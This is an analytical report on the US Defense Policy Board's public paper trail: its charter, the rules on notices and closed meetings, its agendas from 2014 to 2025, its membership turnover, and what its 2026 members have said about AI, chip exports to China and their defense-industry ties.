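# The Defense Policy Board's public record on artificial intelligence and emerging technology

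## What the board is and what it has to publish

The Defense Policy Board is a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. It was established in 1985, and its members have included former secretaries of state, members of Congress, retired officers and investors. They hold closed meetings a few times a year to hear classified briefings and advise the department's leaders on strategy and defense policy. Little of that advice becomes public. Researchers studying the board's recommendations on artificial intelligence, cyber operations or technology competition with China have to rely largely on the paperwork that federal law requires of such committees and on what individual members tell the press.

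### Whom it advises, and on what

The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Policy Board*, filed on 1 September 2023, sets out the board's remit. The board advises the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, and reports to them through the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. It has four areas of work: issues central to the department's strategic planning; what the structure and modernization of US forces mean for the department's ability to carry out its strategy; regional defense policies; and any other matter of special interest that one of those three officials chooses. None of the four mentions technology by name. A question about AI could fall under modernization or planning, and the last area would cover it in any case, so the list doesn't show whether the board has ever taken one up.

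The board works only on questions assigned to it in written terms of reference. One of the same three officials must approve these terms unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise. A Pentagon employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls each meeting, prepares the agenda, attends the whole session and may adjourn it. The department expected three or four meetings a year, at an annual operating cost of about $88,400 plus half a staff post. That leaves little room for the board to do its own research, and its members depend heavily on briefings from officials.

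The Secretary or Deputy Secretary appoints members for terms of one to four years, which must be renewed every year. Without special approval, members may not serve more than two consecutive terms or sit on more than two Pentagon advisory committees at once. Members from outside government become special government employees, unpaid except for travel. They are supposed to use their own best judgment, represent no particular point of view and have no conflicts of interest. The public cannot easily check for such conflicts. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the financial disclosure of one new member, a venture capitalist, stays sealed. His firm has invested in companies with Pentagon contracts, including OpenAI, according to *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (NOTUS, 2026).

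Under the federal rules on advisory committees, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), whoever appointed a member can remove them before their fixed term ends, unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise.

The board only gives advice. One of the opening findings of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law behind those rules, is that such committees should be "advisory only" and that the responsible official should settle every matter they consider, according to the text reproduced by Access Reports. Under the board's charter, the Under Secretary "may act upon" its advice, but he may also ignore it. When a committee that advises the President submits a public report, Congress must receive a follow-up within a year on what became of the recommendations. That requirement does not apply to a committee that a department head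 set up to advise himself, as this one is. The public may therefore never learn whether the Pentagon followed a recommendation, even if the recommendation itself is published.

### From charter to minutes

FACA presumes openness but allows agencies to make exceptions. It first requires a charter. A committee may not meet or take any action until the agency has filed its charter with the agency head, the relevant committees of Congress, the Library of Congress, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration secretariat that oversees all advisory committees. A charter for a committee of this kind lapses after two years unless the agency renews it.

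The board's next renewal, due in 2027, may be more informative than past ones. Under the current rules, an agency that renews a committee has to publish a determination in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that the committee serves the public interest. That determination should include a summary of the committee's accomplishments. The board's last renewal came before those rules took effect, and the published notice has no such summary.

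The agency must also publish a notice in the Federal Register before each meeting. For most of the board's recent history, the notice had to appear at least 15 calendar days ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). The General Services Administration reduced the minimum to seven days, effective 16 December 2025, in a rule titled *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025). The 15-day minimum applied to the board's meetings up to the spring of 2025. The board had no announced members when the rule took effect, and the members whom the Pentagon named in 2026 meet under the seven-day minimum.

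Both versions allow exceptions. The President may shorten the period for national security reasons, and the agency may do so in exceptional circumstances if it gives its reasons in the notice. The board's notices have sometimes been late. For example, the Department of Defense published the notice for the meeting on 5 and 6 December 2023 only eleven days ahead.

The notice has to give the time, place and purpose of the meeting, a summary of the agenda, and whether the public may attend. For a closed meeting, this is often the fullest description outsiders get. Because officials write it before the meeting, a topic on the agenda is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the board to hear about it, weaker evidence that the discussion took place as planned, and no evidence of what members concluded.

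To close a meeting to the public, the Designated Federal Officer asks for approval and cites the legal exemption that applies. The agency head or a delegate must then give a written determination with reasons, and the agency must provide a copy to anyone who requests it. For this board, the Under Secretary for Policy, or whoever is acting in that post, makes the determination after consulting the department's FACA attorney.

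The board relies on 5 U.S.C. 552b(c)(1), the first of ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, an open-meetings law whose exemptions FACA borrows. It applies only if an executive order authorizes officials to keep the matter secret in the interest of national defense or foreign policy, and officials have properly classified it. A conversation about military AI that drew only on published research and company announcements would not qualify, even if the topic were sensitive.

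FACA permits closing "any portion" of a meeting that qualifies (U.S. Code, 2022), which suggests that a board would close the intelligence briefing and open the rest. The Pentagon instead uses a stock sentence to justify closing the whole meeting. In its December 2024 notice for a session on trends in the future security environment, the Department of Defense (2024) stated that the classified discussions were "so inextricably intertwined with unclassified material" that nobody could reasonably separate the two. It used the same sentence to close the December 2023 meeting, whose agenda included findings on the war in Ukraine, and another meeting, on Taiwan, that it announced in 2023.

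The claim may well be true each time, because a member who has just heard a secret assessment of Chinese forces cannot easily discuss the unclassified part of the subject without drawing on the classified part. But the wording never varies, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether anyone considered splitting a particular agenda. The written determination might show this, and it is one of the few documents about a closed meeting that the public can get on request.

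Closing a meeting removes the duty to admit the public and the public's statutory right to attend and be heard, but the duties to announce the meeting and keep detailed minutes remain. The minutes must list who attended, describe fully and accurately what the members discussed and concluded, and include every report the committee received, issued or approved. The chair must certify them within 90 days.

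The regulations use "must" for keeping and certifying minutes but "should" for posting them. They also use "should" for the committee website, where a reader would hope to find the charter, roster, notices, minutes and any recommendations. In August 2026 the board's own page, *Defense Policy Board*, on the site of the Department of War (the new name used in the Pentagon's releases that year), had a mission statement and a note that points of contact "will be updated soon".

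A committee that closes its meetings must also issue a public report at least once a year, with a summary of its activities and anything else the public would find informative. Anyone can send the board a written statement at any time, about a planned agenda or its mission in general. The Designated Federal Officer must make sure members receive it, but the rules do not require a reply.

Some activities that might look like board work do not have to follow these steps. Two or more members may meet in private and without notice solely to collect information or analyze facts, as long as they do not deliberate. FACA also does not cover advice that people give as individuals. If the Secretary calls one member for a view on autonomous weapons, the call is not a board meeting and requires no notice or minutes.

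### What exists but stays unpublished

The notices show that other documents exist. The 2023 notice on Taiwan listed a final classified deliberation on the "Taiwan topic terms of reference", so officials had written down the board's task. It also listed a briefing on North Korea from the National Intelligence Council, which presumably came with slides or a paper. In December 2024 the members were to develop recommendations and present them to Lloyd Austin, then the Secretary of Defense. A reader would need the task, the briefing and the recommendations to know what the board advised, but FACA doesn't require the Pentagon to put any of them online.

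Under the charter, the public may inspect and copy the board's records, subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to government documents. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) regulations, an agency may not make people go through FOIA's procedures to get committee records that FACA already makes available. FOIA's exemptions still apply, however, and the first covers properly classified information. An agency may even decline to confirm that a document exists if its existence is classified.

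FOIA obliges an agency to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Unclassified and secret remarks may be impossible to separate in a live conversation, but on paper an official can black out one paragraph and release the next. The "inextricably intertwined" ground for closing a meeting therefore does not settle whether its minutes or terms of reference should be released. FOIA covers only records that exist, so if the members gave their recommendations to the Secretary aloud, a request could recover at most what somebody wrote down.

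The most likely places to look may be outside the meetings. Austin's 2021 order for a review of all advisory committees, the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), called for an evidence-backed "in-depth business case" for each. A similar but more specific order, attached to the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), gave the office responsible for each committee 14 days to submit the committee's terms of reference, its current activities (including final products and the implementation of any recommendations), and one page on how its advice had benefited the country. Every submission had to be unclassified. If the Under Secretary's office complied, the Pentagon holds an unclassified account of what the Defense Policy Board did and what came of it. The department could still try to withhold that account under a separate exemption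 for internal deliberation.

### Dismissals and renewals, 2020 to 2026

The board's membership has turned over wholesale more than once since 2020, and the gaps matter when reading its record. In November 2020, after the presidential election, the Pentagon confirmed that it had removed several members. Fox News' *Firings, resignations rock Pentagon in final weeks of Trump term* cited a count of 11, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. In December, acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller announced eight intended replacements in the Department of Defense's *Statement on New Appointments to the Defense Policy Board*. A week earlier, the department had named Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist, as the board's intended chair. Miller was still making appointments on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer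 (2021).

Austin suspended nearly all the Pentagon's advisory committees and ended the service of everyone on this board by 16 February 2021. A senior defense official told reporters that Miller's rush of removals and appointments had driven the decision. On 3 September, Defense News (2021) reported that Austin had agreed to restart 16 committees, including the Defense Policy Board, and that the Pentagon was naming members. By then the board had been empty for about six and a half months.

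The next gap was longer. On 23 April 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth, citing a need for "fresh thinking", ordered an end to the service of all members of the committees under review, with notification due by 25 April. He asked for recommended replacements within 30 days, but the summer passed without any announcement. On 26 August, six days before the 2023 charter was due to expire, the Department of Defense (2025) published a notice renewing the board with the same four areas of work and a cap of 20 members, down from 25. Bertuca (2025) observed in *Defense Policy Board renewed* that it was unclear who would fill the seats.

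The Department of War named 15 members to the board on Monday 29 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). The announcement came 430 days after the notification deadline, and for the last 307 of those days the board had a renewed mandate but no publicly appointed members. Hegseth's memo let the Deputy Secretary keep individual members for national security reasons, so the seats may not all have been empty, but the Pentagon announced no such exception for this board. A search for the board's advice on AI from late April 2025 to the end of June 2026 should therefore find nothing, more likely because the board had no members than because its advice was secret.

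## What the meeting records disclose about technology

None of the agendas for the 20 meetings in the table mentions AI or autonomous weapons. One meeting was entirely about a commercial technology, 5G mobile networks, and a few dealt with space weapons. Most of the others took up a country or a military problem. The table covers meetings that the Department of Defense scheduled between September 2014 and January 2025, but it omits the board's June 2015 and October 2018 meetings, among others.

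| Meeting | Subject | Technology named or implied | Days from notice to meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 Sept 2014 | Iraq | None | 0 |
| 11–12 Jan 2016 | Turkey | None | 21 |
| 9 May 2016 | Iran | None | 19 |
| 18–19 Jan 2018 | National strategy and nuclear reviews | Missile defense; "technology" in an office's name | 28 |
| 24–25 May 2018 | Space and missile defense review | Space systems, missile defense | 10 |
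| 13–14 Mar 2019 | 5G | 5G | 15 |
| 17–18 June 2019 | Competition below armed conflict | 5G (recommendations) | 12 |
| 19 Nov 2019 | Priorities in Africa | None | 1 |
| 3–4 Mar 2020 | Alignment of China and Russia | None | 6 |
| 6–7 Oct 2020 | Long-term China strategy; deterrence in space | Space systems | 4 |
| 7–8 June 2022 | War in Ukraine | None | 14 |
| 6–7 Sept 2022 | Chinese and Russian orbital weapons | Orbital bombardment, space-to-ground weapons | 11 |
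| 13–14 Dec 2022 | Information operations | "Emerging technology", social media; cyber implied | −1 (second day of meeting) |
| 7–8 Mar 2023 | Information operations across government | None | 6 |
| 13–14 June 2023 | Chinese coercion of Taiwan | None | 6 |
| 11–12 Sept 2023 | China, US forces and industry | Weapons production implied | 14 |
| 5–6 Dec 2023 | Policy toward Russia through 2050 | None | 11 |
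| 5–6 Mar 2024 | Chinese attack on defense critical infrastructure | Cyber implied | 7 |
| 26–27 June 2024 | Mobilization for a long war | Weapons production implied | 0 |
| 7 Jan 2025 | Future security environment | "Technological change" | 8 |

### Late notices

Only four of the 20 notices met the 15-day minimum that applied at the time, and none has done so since March 2019. Two missed it by one day. The Department of Defense published its notice of the Africa meeting one day ahead, and three notices appeared when the meeting had already begun or was about to begin.

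At least 13 of the 16 late notices included a formal waiver. In the 2014 notice on Iraq, the Department of Defense attributed the delay to "difficulties finalizing the meeting agenda". In the other 12, it cited circumstances beyond its control without explaining them.

Late notice keeps the public from using its right to comment on an agenda. Comments for the meeting that began on Tuesday 13 December 2022 were due two business days earlier, but the Federal Register first displayed the notice at 8:45 that Tuesday morning, 15 minutes after the meeting started. Eight of the 20 notices gave less than seven days, so the shorter minimum now in force would not have solved the problem.

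### How the Pentagon announced a technology study

The earliest notices are too brief to show whether the board discussed technology. The agendas for the 2016 meetings on Turkey (Department of Defense, 2015) and Iran (Department of Defense, 2016) each consisted of one line about "national security issues regarding" the country.

The Department of Defense's notice for the January 2018 meeting lists an item called "Acquisition, Technology and Logistics future". The item was probably about reorganization, because the department split up the Pentagon office of that name two weeks later. The next meeting, in May 2018, had more technical content. The department scheduled briefings on space intelligence and missile defense, a panel of space specialists and a talk titled "Warfighting 2025".

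The March 2019 meeting is the best example of a technology study. The Department of Defense's notice put 5G in the first line of the agenda and listed speakers on the intelligence threat, radio spectrum, technical standards and supply chains. General Paul Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, was one of two officers who gave the military's view. Executives from Qualcomm, AT&T and Verizon formed an industry panel, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission spoke about partnerships between government and companies. On the second day the members were to deliberate and report to John Rood, the Under Secretary for Policy.

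The study continued into June, when the Department of Defense scheduled further deliberation on 5G recommendations and a report to Acting Secretary Patrick Shanahan. The agenda shows that the board was working toward formal advice but does not include the advice itself. Neither notice mentions China in connection with 5G, although the topics included "supply chain" and "technology leadership" and American officials were then campaigning against the Chinese supplier Huawei.

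The two 2020 agendas that named China mentioned no technology other than space. For the March meeting on China's alignment with Russia, the Department of Defense invited the Commerce and Treasury departments and the Pentagon's long-range analysis office, the Office of Net Assessment. Commerce administers controls on technology exports, so technology may have come up. Liang (2020) reported in *Defense Policy Board to discuss China strategy, space deterrence* that the October meeting combined a "long-term China strategy" with a review of a congressionally ordered study on deterrence in space.

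### The information operations study, December 2022 to June 2023

The board probably came closest to AI in its study of information operations, military activity meant to influence what an adversary or a foreign public believes and decides. In its notice for the first of three meetings, the Department of Defense described a review of its role, capabilities and organization in this field, "including the application of emerging technology" and the evolution of social media platforms.

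AI would fit that description well, because software that can write propaganda, translate it and choose its audience matters to anyone planning an influence campaign. But "emerging technology" is a broad term, and the notice gives no examples.

Most of the scheduled briefers came from special operations, the part of the military that runs psychological operations. Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh, the deputy commander of Cyber Command, was to cover how his command develops its forces and approaches "information effects". This suggests members would hear more about using cyber operations to influence people than about protecting networks. Rear Admiral Ronald Foy of the Joint Staff was to present case studies in "perception management" and then lead a scenario exercise with the Under Secretary for Policy.

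The minutes, published as the Department of Defense's *Closed Meeting Report of the Defense Policy Board*, list Haugh as a speaker, whereas the notice had marked his attendance "to be confirmed". They also list China and cyber briefers from the Defense Intelligence Agency, analysts from the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, and an intelligence office concerned with foreign influence. The notice had mentioned intelligence briefings without naming the agencies. The 17 members present therefore had at least two sources of expertise on cyber operations.

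The briefers' topics are harder to determine. The members were also due to settle their findings from September's meeting on orbital weapons and brief the Secretary on them, so the space analysts may have come for that. Part of the minutes also seems to have been copied from the plan for the meeting, because it is in the future tense. The Joint Staff "will lead" a scenario discussion, and the members "will address" emerging technology. The minutes are therefore weak evidence that either discussion took place.

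In March 2023 the board considered how well military information operations fit with other government efforts to influence foreign audiences. The Department of Defense's notice, which has no reference to technology, listed speakers from the State Department, the CIA and the White House, including John Kirby, the National Security Council's coordinator for strategic communications. The department's minutes record 13 members and one briefer whom the notice did not name, Austin Long, the Joint Staff's deputy director for strategic stability. His field is closer to nuclear deterrence than to propaganda, and the minutes give no reason for his attendance.

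The third meeting, in June 2023, was mainly about Taiwan, but the first item on its agenda was a classified deliberation on the information operations terms of reference, which members had discussed in December and March. The Department of Defense's minutes for June cover Taiwan but omit that item. Either the members dropped it or officials left it out of the minutes. The public record of the study ends there and doesn't show what, if anything, the board recommended about emerging technology.

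### A Chinese attack on critical infrastructure, March 2024

The board met on 5 and 6 March 2024 to assess the effects of a Chinese attack on defense critical infrastructure, the military and civilian facilities and networks that US forces depend on to deploy and fight. In the Department of Defense's notice, the word "cyber" appears only in the title of one briefer, Iranga Kahangama, the assistant secretary for cyber, infrastructure, risk and resilience at the Department of Homeland Security.

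The program was to start with Thomas Sisk, the defense intelligence officer for China, describing the threat and two other officials estimating the impact of attacks inside the United States. Rebecca Zimmerman, the acting head of homeland defense policy, would then explain the department's plans for protecting the infrastructure. In the afternoon, Kahangama and a White House adviser on resilience were to join her to discuss the "wartime" threat from China. The commanders responsible for defending North America and for transporting US forces were last on the program.

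This discussion of Chinese attacks very likely included cyberattacks. Kahangama's post covers both cyber policy and infrastructure, and four weeks before the meeting, on 7 February 2024, US security agencies had publicly warned that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves inside American infrastructure networks to disrupt them in a crisis.

It is less clear how large a part cyberattacks played. Nobody from Cyber Command or the National Security Agency was on the list, although Cyber Command had sent its deputy commander to the information operations meeting. China could also attack ports, bases and power supplies with missiles or sabotage, and the general in charge of North American defense must plan for those too. The board may have spent most of its time on how quickly the military could recover from damage, whatever the cause.

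On the second day, the members had two hours to finish deliberating and advise Secretary Lloyd Austin. Their advice may have dealt with software security, backup power or spare transport capacity. The agenda does not show which, and it gives even less reason to conclude that the board considered AI as a tool for attacking or defending networks.

### Orbital weapons, industry and future trends

The September 2022 meeting had a more specific technical subject, fractional orbital bombardment systems and space-to-ground weapons. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circle, so it can approach from unexpected directions. In its notice, the Department of Defense asked how such weapons could affect deterrence if China or Russia developed them, and how the United States might respond. Intelligence agencies, Space Command, the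 Missile Defense Agency and the State Department's arms control office were to brief the members.

The Department of Defense's minutes show that the Deputy Secretary had assigned the question. The members also took part in a tabletop exercise on a classified Pacific scenario to give the Deputy Secretary their input. Neither document describes the scenario, though an exercise like that could involve drones, cyberattacks or AI.

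The September 2023 meeting covered China, US military capabilities, budgets and the industrial base. The Department of Defense listed the officials in charge of its finances, program evaluation and weapons buying, and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The June 2024 meeting examined whether the department could mobilize enough people and produce enough equipment for a long, intense war. In its notice, the department assigned the topic of production to William LaPlante, its weapons-buying chief, and gave much of the remaining time to personnel, the National Guard and the military services' plans. Producing modern weapons involves software and electronics, but neither agenda singles them out.

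Drones do not appear on the agenda of either meeting that covered Ukraine, although both meetings took place during a war in which each side relied heavily on them. The Department of Defense's notice for June 2022 listed intelligence, security conditions, budget priorities and the National Defense Strategy. In December 2023 the department scheduled findings on the war at the end of a meeting about policy toward Russia through 2050.

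According to the Department of Defense's notice for the January 2025 meeting, the Defense Intelligence Agency was to give a briefing on trends in the Indo-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East that covered geopolitics, problems that cross borders and "technological change." The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group was also to help members identify alternative futures for which the Pentagon should plan. AI would have been an obvious example of technological change by 2025, so this is the agenda most likely to have included it after the information operations study. But technology was only part of one briefing, and the meeting lasted just over six hours, including the members' advice to Austin.

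No notice of a later meeting appears to have been published by early December 2026, five months after the Pentagon named the new members reported by the Washington Examiner.

### What minutes and readouts add

The Pentagon occasionally issues a press statement, or readout, about the board. The June 2023 readout, issued before the meeting, mainly announced the appointment of a new member, Rexon Ryu. In it, the Pentagon's press secretary described the meeting's subject as "potential coercive action and territorial dispute scenarios in the Indo-Pacific" and did not mention Taiwan or China.

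The Department of Defense's notice of the same meeting, published six days beforehand, was far more detailed. It named Taiwan and China and listed 13 agenda items, most of them on how particular countries would react to Chinese coercion. The minutes are shorter, but they show that the speakers differed from those announced. The notice scheduled two briefings by Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security, and the minutes do not list him among the speakers. They list the deputy commander of US Africa Command in place of his superior.

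No comparable readout seems to be public for June 2024, but the minutes give more detail than the notice, which said only that the members would advise Amanda Dory, the acting Under Secretary for Policy. According to the Department of Defense's minutes, they recommended changes to the department's "authorities, policies, structures, and oversight mechanisms", among other things. This identifies the kinds of advice they gave, but not which changes they wanted. The minutes of the four meetings from September 2022 to June 2023 don't describe the kinds of advice given.

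The June 2024 minutes are on the Pentagon's policy website but missing from its archive. The Department of War calls its *Defense Policy Board Meeting Minutes Archive* a repository for "all past" minutes, but it lists seven meetings, from September 2022 to March 2024. An earlier version under the Department of Defense's name listed the same seven. The other 12 of the 20 meetings in the table, including both 5G meetings, have no minutes in the archive or anywhere else on the site that a reader could readily find.

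The January 2025 minutes are also missing. The deadline for certifying them was 7 April 2025, more than two weeks before Hegseth's dismissal order, so the dismissals don't explain the gap. The minutes may well exist, but officials may not have posted them.

### Why AI may have come up anyway

An agenda may not mention AI even when AI is part of the problem that officials want the board to consider. The January 2018 meeting covered the National Defense Strategy, but the notice gives only the strategy's title. The strategy's public summary, which the Pentagon released on the second day of the meeting, lists AI and autonomy among the technologies changing the character of war.

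On 28 August 2023, the day the notice of the board's September meeting appeared, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Two weeks later, the board was scheduled to hear from the department's finance and weapons-buying chiefs about the forces and industry needed to compete with China. Someone probably mentioned Replicator at the meeting, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

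Members can also raise subjects themselves. In January 2025, they were to draw on their "own expertise and experience" when discussing future trends. Such remarks cannot be known from an agenda, and the board's minutes are so short that they are unlikely to include them.

AI does not appear on the agendas, though a study of it on the scale of the 5G one would probably have left some trace in the notices. The 5G notices show that the Pentagon was willing to name a sensitive technology, list the experts and announce that recommendations would follow. None of the 20 notices lists the Pentagon's AI office or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering among the briefers. An AI study could still be missing from the notices if it took place at a meeting outside the table or if officials regarded even the subject as secret.

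## What members have said about AI and China

Members' essays and interviews are much easier to find than the board's advice, but they can't replace it. The board advises the Pentagon after its members deliberate on a question assigned by officials. A member who criticizes chip exports on television is giving a personal view, even if the rest of the board agrees. To judge what a statement could show about the board, a reader needs to know when it was made, whether the speaker was a member at the time, and whether the speaker mentioned the board's work.

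No meeting has been announced since Hegseth appointed the current members in June 2026, so they have had no known board discussions to describe. Their writing from before June shows only the opinions they brought to the board.

### Marc Andreessen on regulation

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, three years before he joined the board. In it he dismissed fears of killer AI, job losses and inequality as "ungrounded panics" and said the West should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can" so that China would not get ahead. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* quotes the essay and calls appointments like his a victory for people who want to slash regulation of AI and autonomous weapons.

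In the essay, Andreessen treats a Chinese lead in AI as a greater danger than the technology. He expects China's government to use AI to control its population and to spread this kind of control abroad. He therefore wants American and Western AI to dominate worldwide, eventually including inside China. He also predicts that AI will reduce deaths in war by helping commanders and political leaders make better decisions.

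This argument is strongest against rules that do little except cause delay, and weaker against testing requirements for weapons, because a weapon that fails in combat also helps China. The essay is about AI in general, so it doesn't show what Andreessen would advise on military questions such as when a person must approve a strike.

Andreessen returned to regulation a year later. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and described American technological supremacy as a political issue of the first rank. Andreessen was not yet on the board. Later that month, the two explained on a podcast why they were backing Donald Trump and complained about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust.

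Masnick (2026), a critic of the two investors, argues that they cared more about access to power than about AI policy. He points to a passage in the podcast where Horowitz complains that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden, and that the head of the securities regulator had turned down at least half a dozen requests. But the passage also mentions meetings with Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. The investors could have wanted more access and also sincerely opposed the policies, so the podcast doesn't show which motive mattered more.

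### Robert Lighthizer on chip exports

Speaking on Fox Business on 17 November 2026, when he was already chairing the board, Lighthizer called for Congress to investigate Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips used for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Lighthizer Urges Congress to Probe Nvidia and U.S. Chip Controls* (2026), he wanted Congress to find out what the company knew about the restrictions on sales to China, whether it had tried to comply, and whether there were other ways around them. He also wanted lawmakers to review the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls.

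The interview came during a dispute over one of Trump's own policies. In December 2025, Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to Chinese companies. The chips would pass through the United States for a security review, and the government would collect a 25% tariff on them. In a letter of 12 November 2026 posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on two congressional committees called the tariff an unconstitutional export tax and said the Commerce Department had approved buyers with ties to China's government and military. They also cited press reports of a Chinese intelligence operation involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Four days later, the administration announced new rules to counter smuggling and restrict China's access to chips through data centers in other countries, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China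 access advanced AI chips* (2026).

Lighthizer called the department's attempt to close the gaps overdue and only a first step. He also disputed that existing rules could solve the problem without new legislation. He compared China's access to advanced chips to the Soviet espionage that exposed American secrets in the 1940s.

He mainly criticized the idea that selling chips to China would keep it reliant on the United States. He likened this to giving the Soviet Union the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile defense program, in the hope of making it dependent, and called the reasoning "beyond preposterous".

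The comparison is a little unfair to those who favor sales, because the Strategic Defense Initiative was a military program, while Nvidia's chips are commercial products whose sales also fund the next generation. But China's dependence on the chips would give Washington leverage only if Washington was willing to cut off supplies and China had no good substitute by then. In the meantime, Chinese companies could use the chips to build better AI.

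These statements were probably not board advice. EconoTimes describes Lighthizer as a former trade representative and doesn't mention the board. He asked Congress to act and criticized a department other than the Pentagon, whereas the board advises Pentagon officials.

Lighthizer and Andreessen both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they might disagree about how. Andreessen wants American AI to dominate inside China, which is a reason to sell there, and Lighthizer rejects one of the main arguments for selling. But Andreessen's essay was not about chips, and he could consistently favor few rules for American developers and strict ones for exports to China. Neither position settles whether Washington should seek an agreement with Beijing on military AI.

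### Michael Pillsbury and Thomas Feddo

Pillsbury is best known for *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), in which he argued that China has a long-term strategy to replace the United States as the leading power. A board member who believes this would probably be suspicious of Chinese promises about technology. But the book predates the current AI competition, and we can't infer from its thesis which chips he would withhold or whether he would support talks on autonomous weapons.

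Feddo has worked on investment screening, another way of keeping technology from China. As the first assistant secretary of the Treasury for investment security, he ran the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the President can block one. Export controls restrict what American companies may sell abroad, while investment screening is meant to cover cases those controls don't, such as a foreign investor buying into an AI startup and gaining access to its technology or data.

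Thomas Feddo was already a member of the board when the National Security Institute published *Thomas P. Feddo, NSI Fellow, Selected as Member* on 6 July 2026. In his comment on the appointment, he said he was excited to contribute to the board's mission of advising the Pentagon's leaders, but he did not mention AI or China. His career suggests that he could advise on Chinese investment in AI companies, but it does not show how strictly he thinks such investment should be screened.

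### Ties to the defense industry

Responsible Statecraft reported that at least eight of the 15 members had close ties to the defense industry and foreign governments. The article describes eight people, who seem to be those members.

| Member | Tie | Current or past |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a firm that invests in military technology startups | Current |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for the government of Saudi Arabia | Current |
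| Tom Feddo | Founder of Rubicon Advisors, a national security consultancy | Current |
| Mike Garcia | Executive at Raytheon, a weapons maker | Past |
| Blake Masters | Executive at Peter Thiel's private investment organization; invests in and advises technology startups | Past; current |
| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at American Global Strategies, a consultancy focused on defense and AI | Current |
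| Christopher Williams | Head of a consultancy whose clients include large contractors and startups | Current |
| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir, a data analytics company | Current |

The headline, that half the board "works for military industry", overstates the evidence. Coleman's reported tie is to a foreign government, Garcia no longer works at Raytheon, and Masters's work with startups counts only if some of them sell to the military. The count of eight could also be too low, because the other seven members may have interests that the article did not cover.

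Berger (2026) repeated the figure in *Andreessen, Anton, Masters Headline Conservative Defense Policy Board*, published in The American Conservative, although two of the new members, Rachel Bovard and Daniel McCarthy, sit on the board of the magazine's publisher. Responsible Statecraft cited both as examples of appointees from outside the industry and noted that McCarthy had seen "no reason" for the United States to join the 12-day war with Iran in 2025. It predicted some tension between members with ties to contractors and members who want fewer foreign commitments.

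Andreessen's interests are the largest of those reported, and they align with his policy views. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Anduril (autonomous weapons), Saronic (autonomous boats), Skydio (drones) and Shield AI (software to fly aircraft), all of which have Pentagon contracts. In March 2026 the Army awarded Anduril an agreement worth $20 billion, and a later funding round valued the company at $61 billion, according to Stanciuc. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described investors such as Andreessen Horowitz as putting more than $1 billion into defense technology while demanding deregulation.

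Wold may have the most direct connection to AI already used in combat. Responsible Statecraft reported that the US military used Palantir's Maven system to help identify and strike more than 3,000 targets in the first week of its war with Iran.

Other criticism has concerned the President's family. Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Guardian, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had invested alongside 1789 Capital, Donald Trump Jr.'s investment fund, in at least three major defense contractors, including Anduril and SpaceX. Masters sits on three corporate boards with links to a co-founder of the fund. Anduril's federal funding rose from about $760 million to about $1.25 billion between comparable periods before and after Trump returned to office. The increase indicates how much money is at stake, but it is not evidence of what Andreessen's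 and Masters's advice achieved, because they joined the Defense Policy Board only in mid-2026.

In 2003, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, found that nine of the board's 30 members had similar ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over two years. Richard Perle resigned as chairman amid allegations of a conflict of interest. Williams was also on the board then, and his firm won work from Boeing and Northrop Grumman while he served.

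Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, told reporters that about half the current board was actively working in the defense industry, compared with a third under George W. Bush. The share has probably risen, but the two counts are hard to compare because the 2003 analysis covered ties to companies with large contracts, while the 2026 one also included consultancies and a lobbyist for a foreign government.

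### The case for industry members, and the rules they follow

Neither the Pentagon nor Andreessen Horowitz answered requests for comment on the Guardian's findings. Stanciuc found no suggestion that Andreessen had done anything improper. Defenders of such appointments, Stanciuc writes, argue that the Pentagon spent decades buying overpriced hardware on 20-year schedules from a shrinking group of contractors, while startups that its purchasing system could not easily reach took the lead in drones, autonomy and AI. They say the people who funded those startups know what the companies can build and what has kept them from selling to the military.

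That knowledge is useful, and a board made up only of former officials might lack it. But Stanciuc points out that an investor in the startups would make the same argument whether or not it was right. The board can also get expertise without making the experts members. The industry executives scheduled for the 5G study were briefers, so members could question them and then deliberate without them.

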